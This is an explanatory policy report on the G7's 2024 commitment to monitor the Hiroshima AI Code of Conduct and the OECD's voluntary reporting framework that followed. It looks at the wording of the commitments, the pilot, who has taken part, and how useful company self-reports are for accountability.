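# The G7 Verona and Trento Ministerial Declaration of March 2024 and the Monitoring of the Hiroshima AI Code of Conduct

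## What the ministers promised and how to read it

The G7 Industry, Technology and Digital Ministerial Declaration is a political statement that ministers of the Group of Seven adopted in Trento, Italy, on 15 March 2024, at the end of a two-day meeting that began in Verona. It has 62 numbered paragraphs and four annexes, on subjects including semiconductors, undersea cables, quantum technology and digital identity. On artificial intelligence (AI), the ministers looked ahead to a toolkit for public administrations, a report on AI in smaller companies, and a way to monitor whether organisations apply the Hiroshima Code of Conduct. The code is a set of voluntary actions for developers of the most advanced AI.

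The G7 members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Global Affairs Canada explains that the members work by consensus and without a treaty. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026), the group has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat. The presidency rotates every year. Italy held it in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026, and the United States follows in 2027. The presiding country sets the priorities, hosts the meetings and pays for the work, so any task left unfinished in December depends on the next country's interest.

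Two members of the Italian government shared the chair in March 2024, according to *G7* (2024), by Italy's Department for Digital Transformation. Adolfo Urso, Minister of Enterprises and Made in Italy, led the day in Verona. Alessio Butti, undersecretary for technological innovation, led the day in Trento, where the ministers adopted the declaration. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), UNESCO and the UN Development Programme contributed expertise.

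The ministerial declaration is easily confused with the Italian G7 Presidency's *Trento AI Declaration*, which came out of a side event in Trento and lists officials from Japan, Italy and Canada and 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The participants supported further work with the OECD on "an implementation framework" for the Code of Conduct. The document does not use the word "monitoring", but the Istituto Affari Internazionali's *The Role of G7 in Promoting a Cooperation Framework for Artificial Intelligence* reports that public officials at the event discussed a voluntary monitoring process.

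### Legal status

The ministers' declaration is not legally binding. According to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven*, this is true of G7 decisions in general, but they carry political weight because of the members' combined size. The International Law Commission, the UN body that studies and codifies international law, is working on a more exact test. In June 2026 its drafting committee provisionally defined a non-binding agreement as a written one that "as such" creates no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. The committee's chair explained that the test depends on whether the participants intended to be bound (Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*). If a text has no express clause about this, the answer depends on the other signs taken together, case by case.

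The declaration does not say that it is non-binding, but its other features all suggest that it is. The ministers "recognise", "welcome", "plan" and "look forward", and they provide no procedure for ratification or for settling disputes. A government that did nothing about monitoring would therefore break no law, and the companies, which are not participants in the declaration, have no obligations under it.

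### The Code of Conduct

The monitoring promise is part of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's work on rules for advanced AI, which the leaders launched in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. On 30 October 2023, in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders welcomed the Code of Conduct, called on developers to commit to it, and asked their ministers for a work plan by the end of the year.

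The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary guidance for those who build "advanced AI systems". The term covers the most advanced foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) and generative AI systems. The G7 set no threshold of size or capability, so it is partly up to each organisation whether it counts itself in. The 11 actions, in short form, are:

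1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks across the AI lifecycle, with internal and independent external testing.
2. Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after deployment.
3. Publicly report what systems can do, where they fall short, and which uses are appropriate.
4. Share information and report incidents among developers, governments, civil society and academia.
5. Develop, carry out and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
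6. Invest in security, including physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Deploy ways for users to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks, where technically feasible.
8. Prioritise research and investment that reduce societal, safety and security risks.
9. Prioritise AI that addresses the world's greatest challenges, such as climate, health and education.
10. Advance international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them.
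11. Manage the quality of input data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Some of these actions are much easier to check from outside than others. Actions 3 and 5 call for publication, so anyone can look for the report or the policy. Action 1 lists seven kinds of risk to test for, from help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to models that copy themselves, but doesn't specify how much testing is enough. It is hard to say what would count as failing action 9. The phrases "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" recur throughout the Code, and a monitoring mechanism can be no more exact about compliance than the Code itself.

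### Three versions of the monitoring promise

G7 governments had twice promised work on monitoring before they met in Verona and Trento, in the Code and in the work plan that the digital ministers issued on 1 December 2023 (G7 (2023)). The G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024) contains a third version of the promise, in paragraph 53 and Annex 3.

| | Code of Conduct, 30 October 2023 | Work plan, 1 December 2023 | Declaration, 15 March 2024 |
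|---|---|---|---|
| What the G7 would do | "commit to develop proposals" to introduce monitoring tools | "will", after consultation, "develop proposal" to introduce them | "look forward to" developing mechanisms (paragraph 53); "identify, develop, and introduce" tools (Annex 3) |
| Purpose | Help organisations stay accountable for carrying out the actions | The same | Foster accountability in AI development; understand the Code's impact and effectiveness |
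| Help from | OECD, Global Partnership on AI, others | OECD and others | OECD support, with input from bodies such as UNESCO and the Global Partnership on AI |
| Date for the tool | None | None, though the work falls under Italy's presidency | None |

(The Global Partnership on AI is an intergovernmental initiative for cooperation on AI.)

The Code's wording is weaker than the table suggests. The governments "commit to develop proposals", but in the next sentence they describe monitoring mechanisms as something "which we may explore to develop". The December plan dropped that phrase. It also added a website listing the organisations that commit to the Code, which is needed to know whom to monitor.

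Italy began recruiting those organisations on 22 January 2024, at an event in Rome where Japan handed over the G7's Digital and Tech Working Group, the officials who carry out the digital ministers' decisions between meetings. The Istituto Affari Internazionali's *The G7 Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2024) describes the event as the launch of a campaign for organisations to join the Code. Companies and other stakeholders were scheduled to speak for 75 of the 120 minutes on the agenda the institute published. In their declaration two months later, the ministers described the event more modestly, as an "awareness raising event".

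The March 2024 declaration promised more than the texts of October and December 2023. A paper setting out options would have satisfied the earlier wording, but it would not satisfy the word "introduce". The purpose was also broader. Tools that "help" organisations stay accountable could be little more than a checklist for internal use, but the ministers now also wanted to understand "the impact and effectiveness of the Code of Conduct", which requires finding out whether the Code has changed anything. Neither of the 2023 texts includes this aim.

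### How firm the promise is

The wording became weaker as the promise expanded. University of Toronto researchers use the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) to decide what counts as a commitment in G7 texts. The G7 has not agreed to this scholarly tool, but its lists of verbs are useful here. "Commit" and "will", used in 2023, are strongly binding in the political sense. "Look forward to", used in paragraph 53, is on the list headed "No Commitment", as is "welcome". In Annex 3, the ministers "welcome the following key actions", including monitoring, and then add that they "plan to work together" to advance them. "Plan to" is close to "intend to", which the manual counts as a commitment.

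By itself, paragraph 53 commits the ministers to nothing, but in paragraph 14 they "remain committed" to advancing the Hiroshima framework "in accordance with the workplan", and the work plan uses the firmer word "will". The Toronto researchers count "remain committed" as a weak commitment because it repeats an old promise without adding to it. The fairest reading is probably that the ministers renewed a firm promise to produce proposals and attached a softer expectation that working tools would follow.

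The choice of verb somewhat predicts compliance. Of the commitments from the 1996 Lyon summit that the Global Governance Program assessed, members complied at an average of 78% with the strongly worded ones and 60% with the weak ones. The manual's interim figures for the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, are 78% and 35%, but the researchers halved the second score as a penalty for low ambition. Without that penalty, it is about 70%. Weak wording is therefore a reason for only some doubt about delivery.

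The governments involved did not describe the promise in the same way either. On the day of adoption, the UK Government's *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2024) summarised it as an intention "to explore the development of mechanisms". This is weaker than the ministers' own wording, which did not use "explore" about monitoring in either paragraph 53 or Annex 3, and closer to the Code's "may explore" of five months before. Italy's Department for Digital Transformation used stronger language the same day, writing that the Italian presidency "commits" to the work. But it referred to monitoring the voluntary *adoption* of the Code, whereas the ministers had agreed to monitor its *application*. Adoption can be monitored by counting the organisations on a list, while monitoring application requires looking at what those organisations do.

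Later descriptions go further than the ministers' declaration. In *News & Updates*, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications presented the Reporting Framework, the OECD questionnaire that was eventually produced, as a mechanism for "checking the status of compliance". The French Foreign Ministry lists a mechanism to "certify" AI actors that successfully apply the Code among the results of the June 2024 leaders' summit. Certification normally means that somebody examines applicants and can refuse them, which the ministers did not promise in March.

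The monitoring described in paragraph 53 would cover only organisations that "will commit to these outcomes on a voluntary basis". A developer can avoid scrutiny by not committing, and the developers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so. Because the Code is voluntary, the ministers could hardly have included other developers without proposing regulation. But the mechanism could work exactly as promised and still provide no information about the companies that most worry the public.

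The monitoring mechanism has no deadline, verifier or sanction, all of which a stricter regime would have. The ministers did set dates for other work, asking for the report on AI in micro, small and medium-sized enterprises (MSMEs) "by the end of the year" and the public-sector toolkit within Italy's presidency. For monitoring, the nearest thing to a date is in paragraph 61, where they plan to carry on all the work in the declaration under the Italian presidency, "with a view to presenting progress" at the leaders' summit in June. The OECD is to give "support", but nobody receives the power to inspect an organisation or test its statements. Organisations face no penalty, not even removal from the list of those committed to the code.

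### Four tests

The ministers' promise is so soft that it is as easy to declare kept as to dismiss as empty. We can draw four fairer questions for judging it from their wording.

1. Does a tool exist? The standard is "introduce", so a proposal or a pilot is not enough. Since the ministers set no date, the end of Italy's presidency in December 2024 is a reasonable point at which to start calling the tool late.

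2. Do the relevant developers use it? The Code is for organisations that build the most advanced systems. Fifty small firms would not make up for the absence of a company whose models lead the field, so the test is about which developers take part more than how many.

3. Does it make them accountable? For that, somebody outside the organisation has to be able to compare its conduct with the 11 actions and notice a gap, and some consequence has to follow, even if it is only embarrassment. A statement that an organisation writes about itself, and that nobody checks, is a start on this but does not get all the way.

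4. Does it show whether the Code works? This is the hardest of the four. A description of what a company does today cannot settle it, because the company might have done the same without any Code. One would need to know what changed after organisations committed, or how they differ from those that never did.

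## How the monitoring mechanism was built and how an organisation reports

In the Reporting Framework, organisations answer questions about themselves, and the OECD publishes the answers without judging them. The March 2024 declaration did not require this design. Its phrase "tools and mechanisms" could also have meant audits, a scoreboard or a complaints procedure. The G7 and the OECD narrowed the options over the next eleven months.

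### From request to draft

After the Trento meeting, the Digital and Tech Working Group asked the OECD to find and develop ways to monitor the Code. The G7 Italian Presidency described this task in two ways. Its *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (October 2024) refers to monitoring the Code's "voluntary application and implementation", while its *G7 Digital & Tech Working Group Finalizes Reporting Framework* (December 2024) refers to monitoring "voluntary adoption", which is much easier. The eventual tool is between the two, since organisations report on how they apply the Code, but in their own words.

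A task force of 17 organisations, listed in the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, informed the mechanism's design. Fourteen are companies or parts of companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other three are a German AI research centre, France's national testing laboratory and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The developers who would later report therefore had a large part in shaping the questions. A voluntary scheme needs their goodwill, but their involvement is a reason not to expect many questions that they would find awkward.

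By June 2024 the G7 had settled on self-reporting. In the communiqué from their summit in Apulia, Italy, the G7 leaders welcomed the development of "a reporting framework for monitoring" the Code and looked forward to a pilot before the digital ministers met again in October. They did not explain why they preferred reports to audits, but the obstacles to an audit are fairly clear. An auditor needs access to staff and systems, funding, and a standard to audit against. The Code does not supply that standard because it so often qualifies its provisions with "as appropriate".

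Italy and the OECD later wrote that the leaders had "reaffirmed their commitment" to the framework. This description is generous, because the leaders used "welcome" and "look forward to", and the Toronto researchers count neither as a commitment. The leaders used the firmer "will" for a different project, a "brand" for participating organisations.

### The pilot

The OECD tested a draft based on the Code's 11 actions from 19 July to 6 September 2024. It gave the 19 July start date in its invitation to participants, and the ministers repeated that date in October. Some sources, including the Italian Presidency's overview and the Center for AI and Digital Policy's web page *Hiroshima AI Process*, give 9 July, which is probably a typing error.

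Twenty organisations from ten countries took part. Six of the countries are European (the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain, Switzerland, Denmark and the Netherlands), and the others are the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. The participants ranged from large technology companies to start-ups, research institutes and consultancies that audit AI. None came from France or from Italy, which held the G7 presidency, although the French company Mistral AI and the Italian company Leonardo belonged to the task force.

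G7 members decided to keep the pilot answers confidential so that participants would be candid, so the public record is a summary, the OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024). Participants liked the draft's broad coverage and its close fit with the Code, and thought it could become an international mechanism for reporting on AI. The OECD also counted their complaints. The right-hand column below compares these complaints with the questionnaire and rules that took effect in 2025.

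| What participants asked for | Organisations (of 20) | The 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Merge repetitive questions | 14 | Some overlap remains: questions 4(e) and 4(f) are both about sharing information on incidents |
| Allow bullet points and hyperlinks | 13 | Organisations may use links, and the OECD checks that they open |
| Give clearer instructions, with word limits and examples | 12 | No word limits, and few examples |
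| Explain terms such as "advanced AI systems" and "unreasonable risks" | 9 | Organisations explain in question 1(a) how they define unreasonable risks |
| Align with other voluntary schemes | 6 | The OECD describes the framework as compatible with similar initiatives |
| Explain how the OECD will use and share answers | 6 | The OECD publishes every report in full |

The request about definitions matters most for monitoring. If each company decides for itself which risks are unreasonable, two companies can both report that they control such risks and mean different things.

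### Completion and launch

G7 members saw the results on 18 September 2024, and the ministers discussed them in Cernobbio, Italy, on 15 October. Their statement, *Ministerial Meeting on Technology and Digital* (G7, 2024), gives their aim "to advance" the framework by the end of the year. The same day, the Italian Presidency set out the remaining work, which was to compare existing reporting schemes to avoid duplication, shorten the text where possible, build an online form, and propose a brand.

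Italy announced on 23 December 2024, eight days before its G7 presidency ended, that the working group had finished the questionnaire. The OECD had planned to open the framework to organisations in the last quarter of 2024, but did so on 7 February 2025, about five weeks after the presidency ended. It opened the framework at an event held with the French government around the AI Action Summit in Paris. The G7 therefore did produce a reporting tool, after a short delay.

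The working group chose written answers without scores. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) examined the result in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two US research organisations. They explain that reporting organisations may write as much or as little as they like, and may describe one model or the whole company. A telephone operator and a model developer can therefore answer the same form, but their answers are hard to compare, although the OECD (2025) promised "comparable information" at the launch.

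Scores would make reports easier to compare, but somebody would have to award them, and the companies don't want them. University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 participating organisations after the launch and proposed ranking or scoring reports, but the proposal met with objections, according to Bogen and colleagues. All 11 had already chosen to report under a system without scores, so the interviews don't show what customers or the public would prefer.

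The G7 was stricter about publication. Some pilot participants wanted to choose between full disclosure and releasing only aggregate results, and four worried about exposing confidential information, but the working group did not give them this choice. The OECD publishes each report in full and tells organisations to leave out anything confidential, although it may ask for supporting material that it does not publish. Full publication is probably the design's best feature for accountability, because customers, journalists and competitors can hold a company to what it reported. The drawback is that companies report only what they are willing to make public.

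The G7 and the OECD also wanted the framework to fit with other reporting schemes. In the pilot, six organisations mentioned overlap with promises they had already made, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers adopted around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. When the OECD (2024) announced the pilot, it argued that a common framework could simplify reporting for companies that operate in several countries. An organisation can therefore reuse much of what it has written elsewhere, which makes taking part less work but also means that a good report may contain little new information.

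### The list and the brand

The G7 had two plans for identifying participants. In the December 2023 work plan, the ministers promised a website listing the organisations that commit to the Code. The Apulia communiqué later proposed a brand to identify organisations that take part in the reporting. In Cernobbio, the ministers still hoped to develop the brand under Italy's presidency, but Italy did not mention it when announcing the finished framework in December 2024.

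The brand then appeared on the OECD's reporting site as the "HAIP Brand", after the initials of the Hiroshima AI Process. It is a web page with the names, logos and reports of organisations that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire. This page is the nearest thing to the promised list, but it leaves out organisations that commit to the Code and never report, so readers cannot see which ones they are.

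Under the OECD's rules, a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certification of compliance, contrary to the French Foreign Ministry's description of a mechanism to "certify" AI actors. The OECD may remove an organisation for any of four reasons:

- it is not based in an eligible country;
- it has not completed the questionnaire for more than a year;
- it does not respond in time to a request for further information;
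- it acted out of line with its report, or knowingly gave inaccurate information.

The power to remove an organisation goes beyond the March 2024 declaration, which had no penalties. The last reason for removal could make a report binding in practice, but the OECD does not check the substance of reports, so somebody else would normally have to discover the mismatch.

### What an organisation has to do

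An organisation may report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI, a set of principles. The organisation does not have to be large or build powerful models. According to Bogen and colleagues, the OECD defines the relevant systems as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This definition would include a spam filter and is far broader than the Code's own term, which covers "the most advanced" models.

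The questionnaire has seven sections. The 2025 version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, contains 39 questions. Version 2.0 has 31 main questions under the same headings.

| Section | Actions of the Code | Questions, 2025 | Questions, version 2.0 | Example of a topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 | 6 | Testing before a system leaves development |
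| 2. Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 | 8 | Protection of unreleased models from theft |
| 3. Transparency reporting | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 | 6 | Sources of training data |
| 4. Governance and incident management | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 | 5 | Staff training on risk policies |
| 5. Content authentication | 7, 10 | 2 | 2 | Watermarks and labels |
| 6. Research and investment in safety | 1, 7, 8 | 4 | 2 | Research on robustness |
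| 7. Human and global interests | 9 | 4 | 2 | Digital literacy programmes |

The form covers all 11 actions, but the number of questions is only a rough guide to the work involved. Question 2(g) of the 2025 version, on information security, has five parts, from cybersecurity policy to detecting insider threats. The OECD estimated that the whole form would take three to four hours, depending on how easily an organisation can gather the information. That seems low for a big company, where the answers are spread across security, legal and research teams. The OECD provides a Word copy to share among these teams, but accepts responses only through the online form.

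An organisation must answer every question in the questionnaire and attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. Before putting the report online, the OECD checks that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that no answer is missing and that the links work. The first round of reports was due by 15 April 2025, and the OECD has accepted reports at any time since then. Organisations must complete the questionnaire again at least every 12 months, and the OECD may ask for more information in between.

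### Version 2.0

Small firms became a bigger concern after the launch. During its 2025 presidency, Canada produced a toolkit to help smaller companies that use AI apply the Code. It identified actions 1 (risk assessment), 2 (monitoring after deployment) and 10 (technical standards) as especially hard for them, according to *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for organisations that plan to report. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues recommended separate guidance for companies of different roles and sizes, and a mix of structured and open questions.

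The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new version is broadly in line with this advice. The OECD (2026) lists four main changes: a simpler format, attention to each organisation's role, links to a catalogue of tools, and coverage of newer technology such as AI agents.

In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, an organisation first marks whether it is a model developer, an application developer (which builds products on top of models), a deployer (which puts AI systems into use) or more than one of these. Icons beside each question show which roles the OECD recommends it for. The question on sources of training data, for instance, is for model developers. The OECD still recommends most of the questions (22 of 31) to deployers.

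Organisations of every size get the same questionnaire and may state their size. Tick-box answers have replaced much of the writing that the previous form required. On cybersecurity, for example, an organisation picks its practices from lists, and a small firm can tick that its model or infrastructure provider is contractually responsible. The new form has fewer main questions but is longer on paper, because many questions have follow-ups that require a written description.

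Tick boxes should make reports easier to compare. Readers can count how many organisations use independent testers, which was difficult when each wrote an essay. But a company that hired an outside tester for one afternoon can tick the same box as one that hired a tester for three months, so readers still have to rely on the written answers to tell them apart.

Most questions have a field for the tools or metrics the organisation uses. The organisation can cite entries in the OECD.AI Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI or propose new ones. A named tool is more informative than a general statement about "robust testing", and other firms can look it up and try it.

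The 2025 questionnaire did not mention AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with some autonomy, often by using other software. In version 2.0, organisations that develop or deploy agents mark which controls they apply: limits on what the agent may do, human approval or interruption, monitoring, and logs of its actions. They may also answer "Not currently implemented", one of the few options in the form for reporting a gap directly. Other questions cover the risks of several agents interacting, emergency controls, and whether users learn that a system is acting on their behalf, for example by making purchases.

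The OECD also made changes beyond the four it listed. Organisations now describe the thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk "unreasonable", or how they make such decisions if they have no formal thresholds. This question is better than the old one, but each organisation still decides for itself what is unreasonable. The OECD added questions about testing in more languages and publishing statistics on how people use AI, based on commitments that AI companies made in New Delhi. In the question on safety research, it replaced "bias and disinformation" and "fairness" with "data quality and representativeness" and "information integrity". It also removed the references to the UN Sustainable Development Goals from section 7.

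Changing the questions after one round makes it harder to judge whether the Code works, because that requires comparing the same organisation over time. A company's 2025 answers no longer line up neatly with its 2026 answers. The seven sections are the same, so readers can still match the answers by topic with some effort.

### The ministers' response in Paris

The G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026, the day after the launch. In their declaration (G7, 2026), they "commend" the revised framework and call it "a key multi-stakeholder platform" for making approaches to AI risk assessment and reporting more coherent. They point to "significantly broader private sector engagement" and support international efforts to spread the framework and widen participation.

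The ministers praise the framework warmly, but they treat it mainly as a way to bring different reporting practices together. They mention neither the Code of Conduct nor the monitoring of its application, which was the point of the March 2024 promise. A day earlier, the OECD (2026) still wrote in a press release that the framework "contributes to monitoring" the Code.

The ministers also announced discussions, during France's presidency, on making AI risk assessment frameworks easier to understand and compare. The OECD and members of an international network of government bodies that work on AI measurement and evaluation are to take part. Comparability had been a stated aim of the OECD's questionnaire since the 2024 pilot, and the ministers evidently thought it needed more work.

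## Whether the reports amount to monitoring

### Who has reported

The OECD published the first round of 19 reports in spring 2025. Bogen and colleagues counted 24 by late November, and the Indian IT company Infosys filed the 25th at the end of December. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) still counted 25 on 4 May 2026. When the OECD launched version 2.0 later that month, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete the new form. The OECD encouraged them to report by 1 September 2026 to be included in its next review.

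By 30 November 2026, the OECD's public list had 35 reports for the year, 31 of which went online on 2 October. Sixteen came from organisations that had also reported in 2025 and 19 from newcomers, bringing the total number of organisations that have reported at least once to 44. The OECD does not seem to have published the next review yet.

The pledges were a poor predictor of who would report. Only about 21 of the roughly 56 organisations that pledged had filed by the end of November. Another 14, including Anthropic, filed without having pledged. Google and Anthropic had both taken part in the first round, and Google very probably filed again too. Amazon and Mistral AI pledged, but neither has a report for 2026.

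| Developer | Member of the OECD's task force | Report in 2025 | Report in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Very probably |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No |

Most leading Western developers have reported at least once. Meta and Mistral AI helped shape the questions but have never answered them. No Chinese developer has reported either, and the eligibility rules appear to exclude them.

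Many of the other participants do not build advanced models. They include a South Korean preparatory school and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. French organisations filed no reports in 2025 and ten in 2026, the year of France's G7 presidency, so recruitment by the host government probably increases participation. No organisation from Italy or the United Kingdom reported in either year.

Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21, have not reported again. The OECD's original rules required a new report after 12 months, and all nine have passed that deadline. Their old reports are still on the list.

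Governments also promote the Code through the HAIP Friends Group, a set of countries that support the Hiroshima principles. Bogen and colleagues count 57 countries and one region as members. A linked Partners' Community had 27 international organisations and companies, which help the governments apply the principles and encourage developers to report. At a meeting in Tokyo in March 2026, the Friends Group adopted an action plan for the year. Organisations from 13 of the group's countries, including Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, could not report under the eligibility rules that Bogen and colleagues examined.

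### What researchers learned from the first round

On 25 September 2025, the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito's analysis of the first 20 submissions. The OECD (2025) summarised their findings favourably, saying that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and AI tools for understanding how models behave. However, the journalist Frank Hersey (2025) pointed out in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that the answers varied widely, partly because the form had so little structure. The OECD's analysis is a useful survey of what companies report doing, but a single round of unverified answers is weak evidence that their methods are improving.

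For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), researchers in Japan, interviewed staff who had written the reports at 11 of the first 19 participants. The interviews took place in April and May 2025 and lasted 30 to 45 minutes per company. Seven of the companies were Japanese, and the others were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Anthropic and the seven remaining participants, most of them smaller organisations, did not take part.

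Some companies wrote their reports for international bodies or regulators, others for business customers, and others for the public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs. Many also valued how answering the questions made their departments coordinate and agree on who was responsible for what. Some companies mostly rearranged information they had already published, while others had to collect it internally. Several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to the departments whose help they needed.

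Interviewees also complained that they could not tell what some questions were for or how much detail to give. Ema and colleagues proposed that each organisation name its intended audience at the start of its report, and that the OECD offer a less repetitive questionnaire. A follow-up guide, the *HAIP Handbook* (2026), includes a worksheet that staff can pass between departments.

Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports available by late November 2025 and sought views from beyond the companies that had taken part. They collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people from companies and civil society, as well as some who had helped design the framework. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the sample does not represent the whole AI field. Researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. Google, Microsoft and Amazon,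 which have all filed reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time it came out.

The study is most useful for its counts, which show how differently organisations interpreted the same form. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, while the rest mixed the two or took another approach. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. According to Bogen and colleagues, Microsoft wrote the longest and Anthropic one of the shortest, at 10 pages.

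Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or other results that would let a reader judge whether the programmes worked. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something without asking how.

The survey also asked organisations that had reported whether completing the form had helped bring about changes in their internal policies, which bears directly on whether the Code has any effect. Bogen and colleagues do not give a count of the answers. They and the Tokyo researchers describe internal benefits, but largely from participants' own accounts. Nobody has yet compared organisations before and after they reported, or compared them with similar organisations that never did.

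### One action, two answers

In question 1(c) of the 2025 questionnaire, the OECD asked how an organisation tests whether a system is fit to move "beyond the development stage". This question is the closest match to the Code's first action, which calls for internal and independent external testing. OpenAI answered as a developer of advanced models. The Canadian telephone company TELUS mainly uses AI in its business, although it also develops some systems.

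OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Before releasing the model GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and had access to versions of the model for several months. The report also names the US and UK AI Safety Institutes and the research organisations METR and Apollo as outside assessors. It links to the system cards, or technical reports, for GPT-4o and another model, o1.

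TELUS is much less specific. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company says it "may use" purple teaming, in which staff from different backgrounds attack a system together and then help to fix it. An internal assessment determines when this is necessary. Before the system goes into use, the team reports its methods, main findings and any remaining risks, but TELUS includes none of these findings in its answer. Elsewhere it mentions independent external tests but does not say who carries them out.

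| | OpenAI | TELUS |
|---|---|---|
| Systems named in the answer | GPT-4o and o1 | None |
| Outside testers named | Four organisations | None |
| Where a reader can find results | System cards for the two models | Nowhere; the testing report is internal |
| What a reader can check | Whether the cards describe the tests, and whether the named testers confirm their part | Whether the linked description of purple teaming exists |
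| What a reader cannot check | Whether OpenAI left out unwelcome results, or tested other models as thoroughly | Which systems TELUS tested, how often, and what it found |

Outsiders can check part of OpenAI's answer. For example, a journalist could ask METR whether it tested o1 and compare its account with the system card. But OpenAI publishes outside assessors' findings only "where possible and relevant", and it decides when that is. In answer to another question, OpenAI says that a model with a "High" capability score needs sufficient safeguards before release. Outsiders would struggle to show that the company had broken this rule, because OpenAI also assigns the score and judges the safeguards.

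TELUS's report shows little more than that the company has a procedure, because it would look much the same whether TELUS had tested every system or almost none. The company's testing may be no worse than OpenAI's. A company that uses AI for customer support faces different risks from one that trains a powerful general model, and it may have good reasons not to publish a list of weaknesses.

Two other answers to the same question passed the OECD's checks despite being far from what a reader might expect. In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the whole answer is one sentence directing readers to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, and most of the report's other answers are similar. The hub may well contain more than other companies' full answers, but Anthropic can change it at any time, and the OECD's copy of the report preserves only the reference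 to it. Bogen and colleagues warn that heavy linking makes it difficult to follow an organisation's practices over time.

TELUS Digital, a related company that filed separately, had the opposite problem. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is 43 pages, longer than OpenAI's, but the answer on testing includes ten standard kinds of software test, such as regression and stress tests, and hardly anything specific to AI. In the next section, the company writes that it "appears to have a comprehensive approach" to risk, which reads as though somebody had summarised its documents without knowing its practices.

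Version 2.0 should make some of these gaps easier to see. Organisations now tick separate boxes for internal and independent red-teaming, and the OECD asks whether any national AI safety institute takes part. Organisations must also describe who decides whether to deploy a system and what evidence that decision requires. These questions are better for judging the first action, but the OECD still does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the answers before publishing them.

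### Is that enough?

The argument for the present design is that its flexibility attracts organisations that a stricter form would deter. Ema and colleagues want readers to treat a report as "credit for transparency efforts". Some participants in their June 2025 consultation in Tokyo thought that organisations should never suffer for taking part, and that submitting a report was commendable in itself.

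At present, a wrong or evasive report usually has no consequences, since the OECD does not look for falsehoods and its grounds for removing an organisation do not include vagueness. Bogen and colleagues see value in the framework but conclude that its broad descriptions limit its use for accountability. They also warn that participants and observers may come to regard the reports as another compliance exercise or as public relations.

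The disagreement is sharpest over ranking. Ema and colleagues heard the objections to their sample ranking at the Tokyo consultation, which brought together most of the interviewees, government officials and academic experts. They then argued against simple rankings because a low position could drive companies out of the voluntary scheme. Companies might also write to improve their scores instead of informing readers, an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They accept that somebody should verify the reports, but would leave external audits to mechanisms outside the framework.

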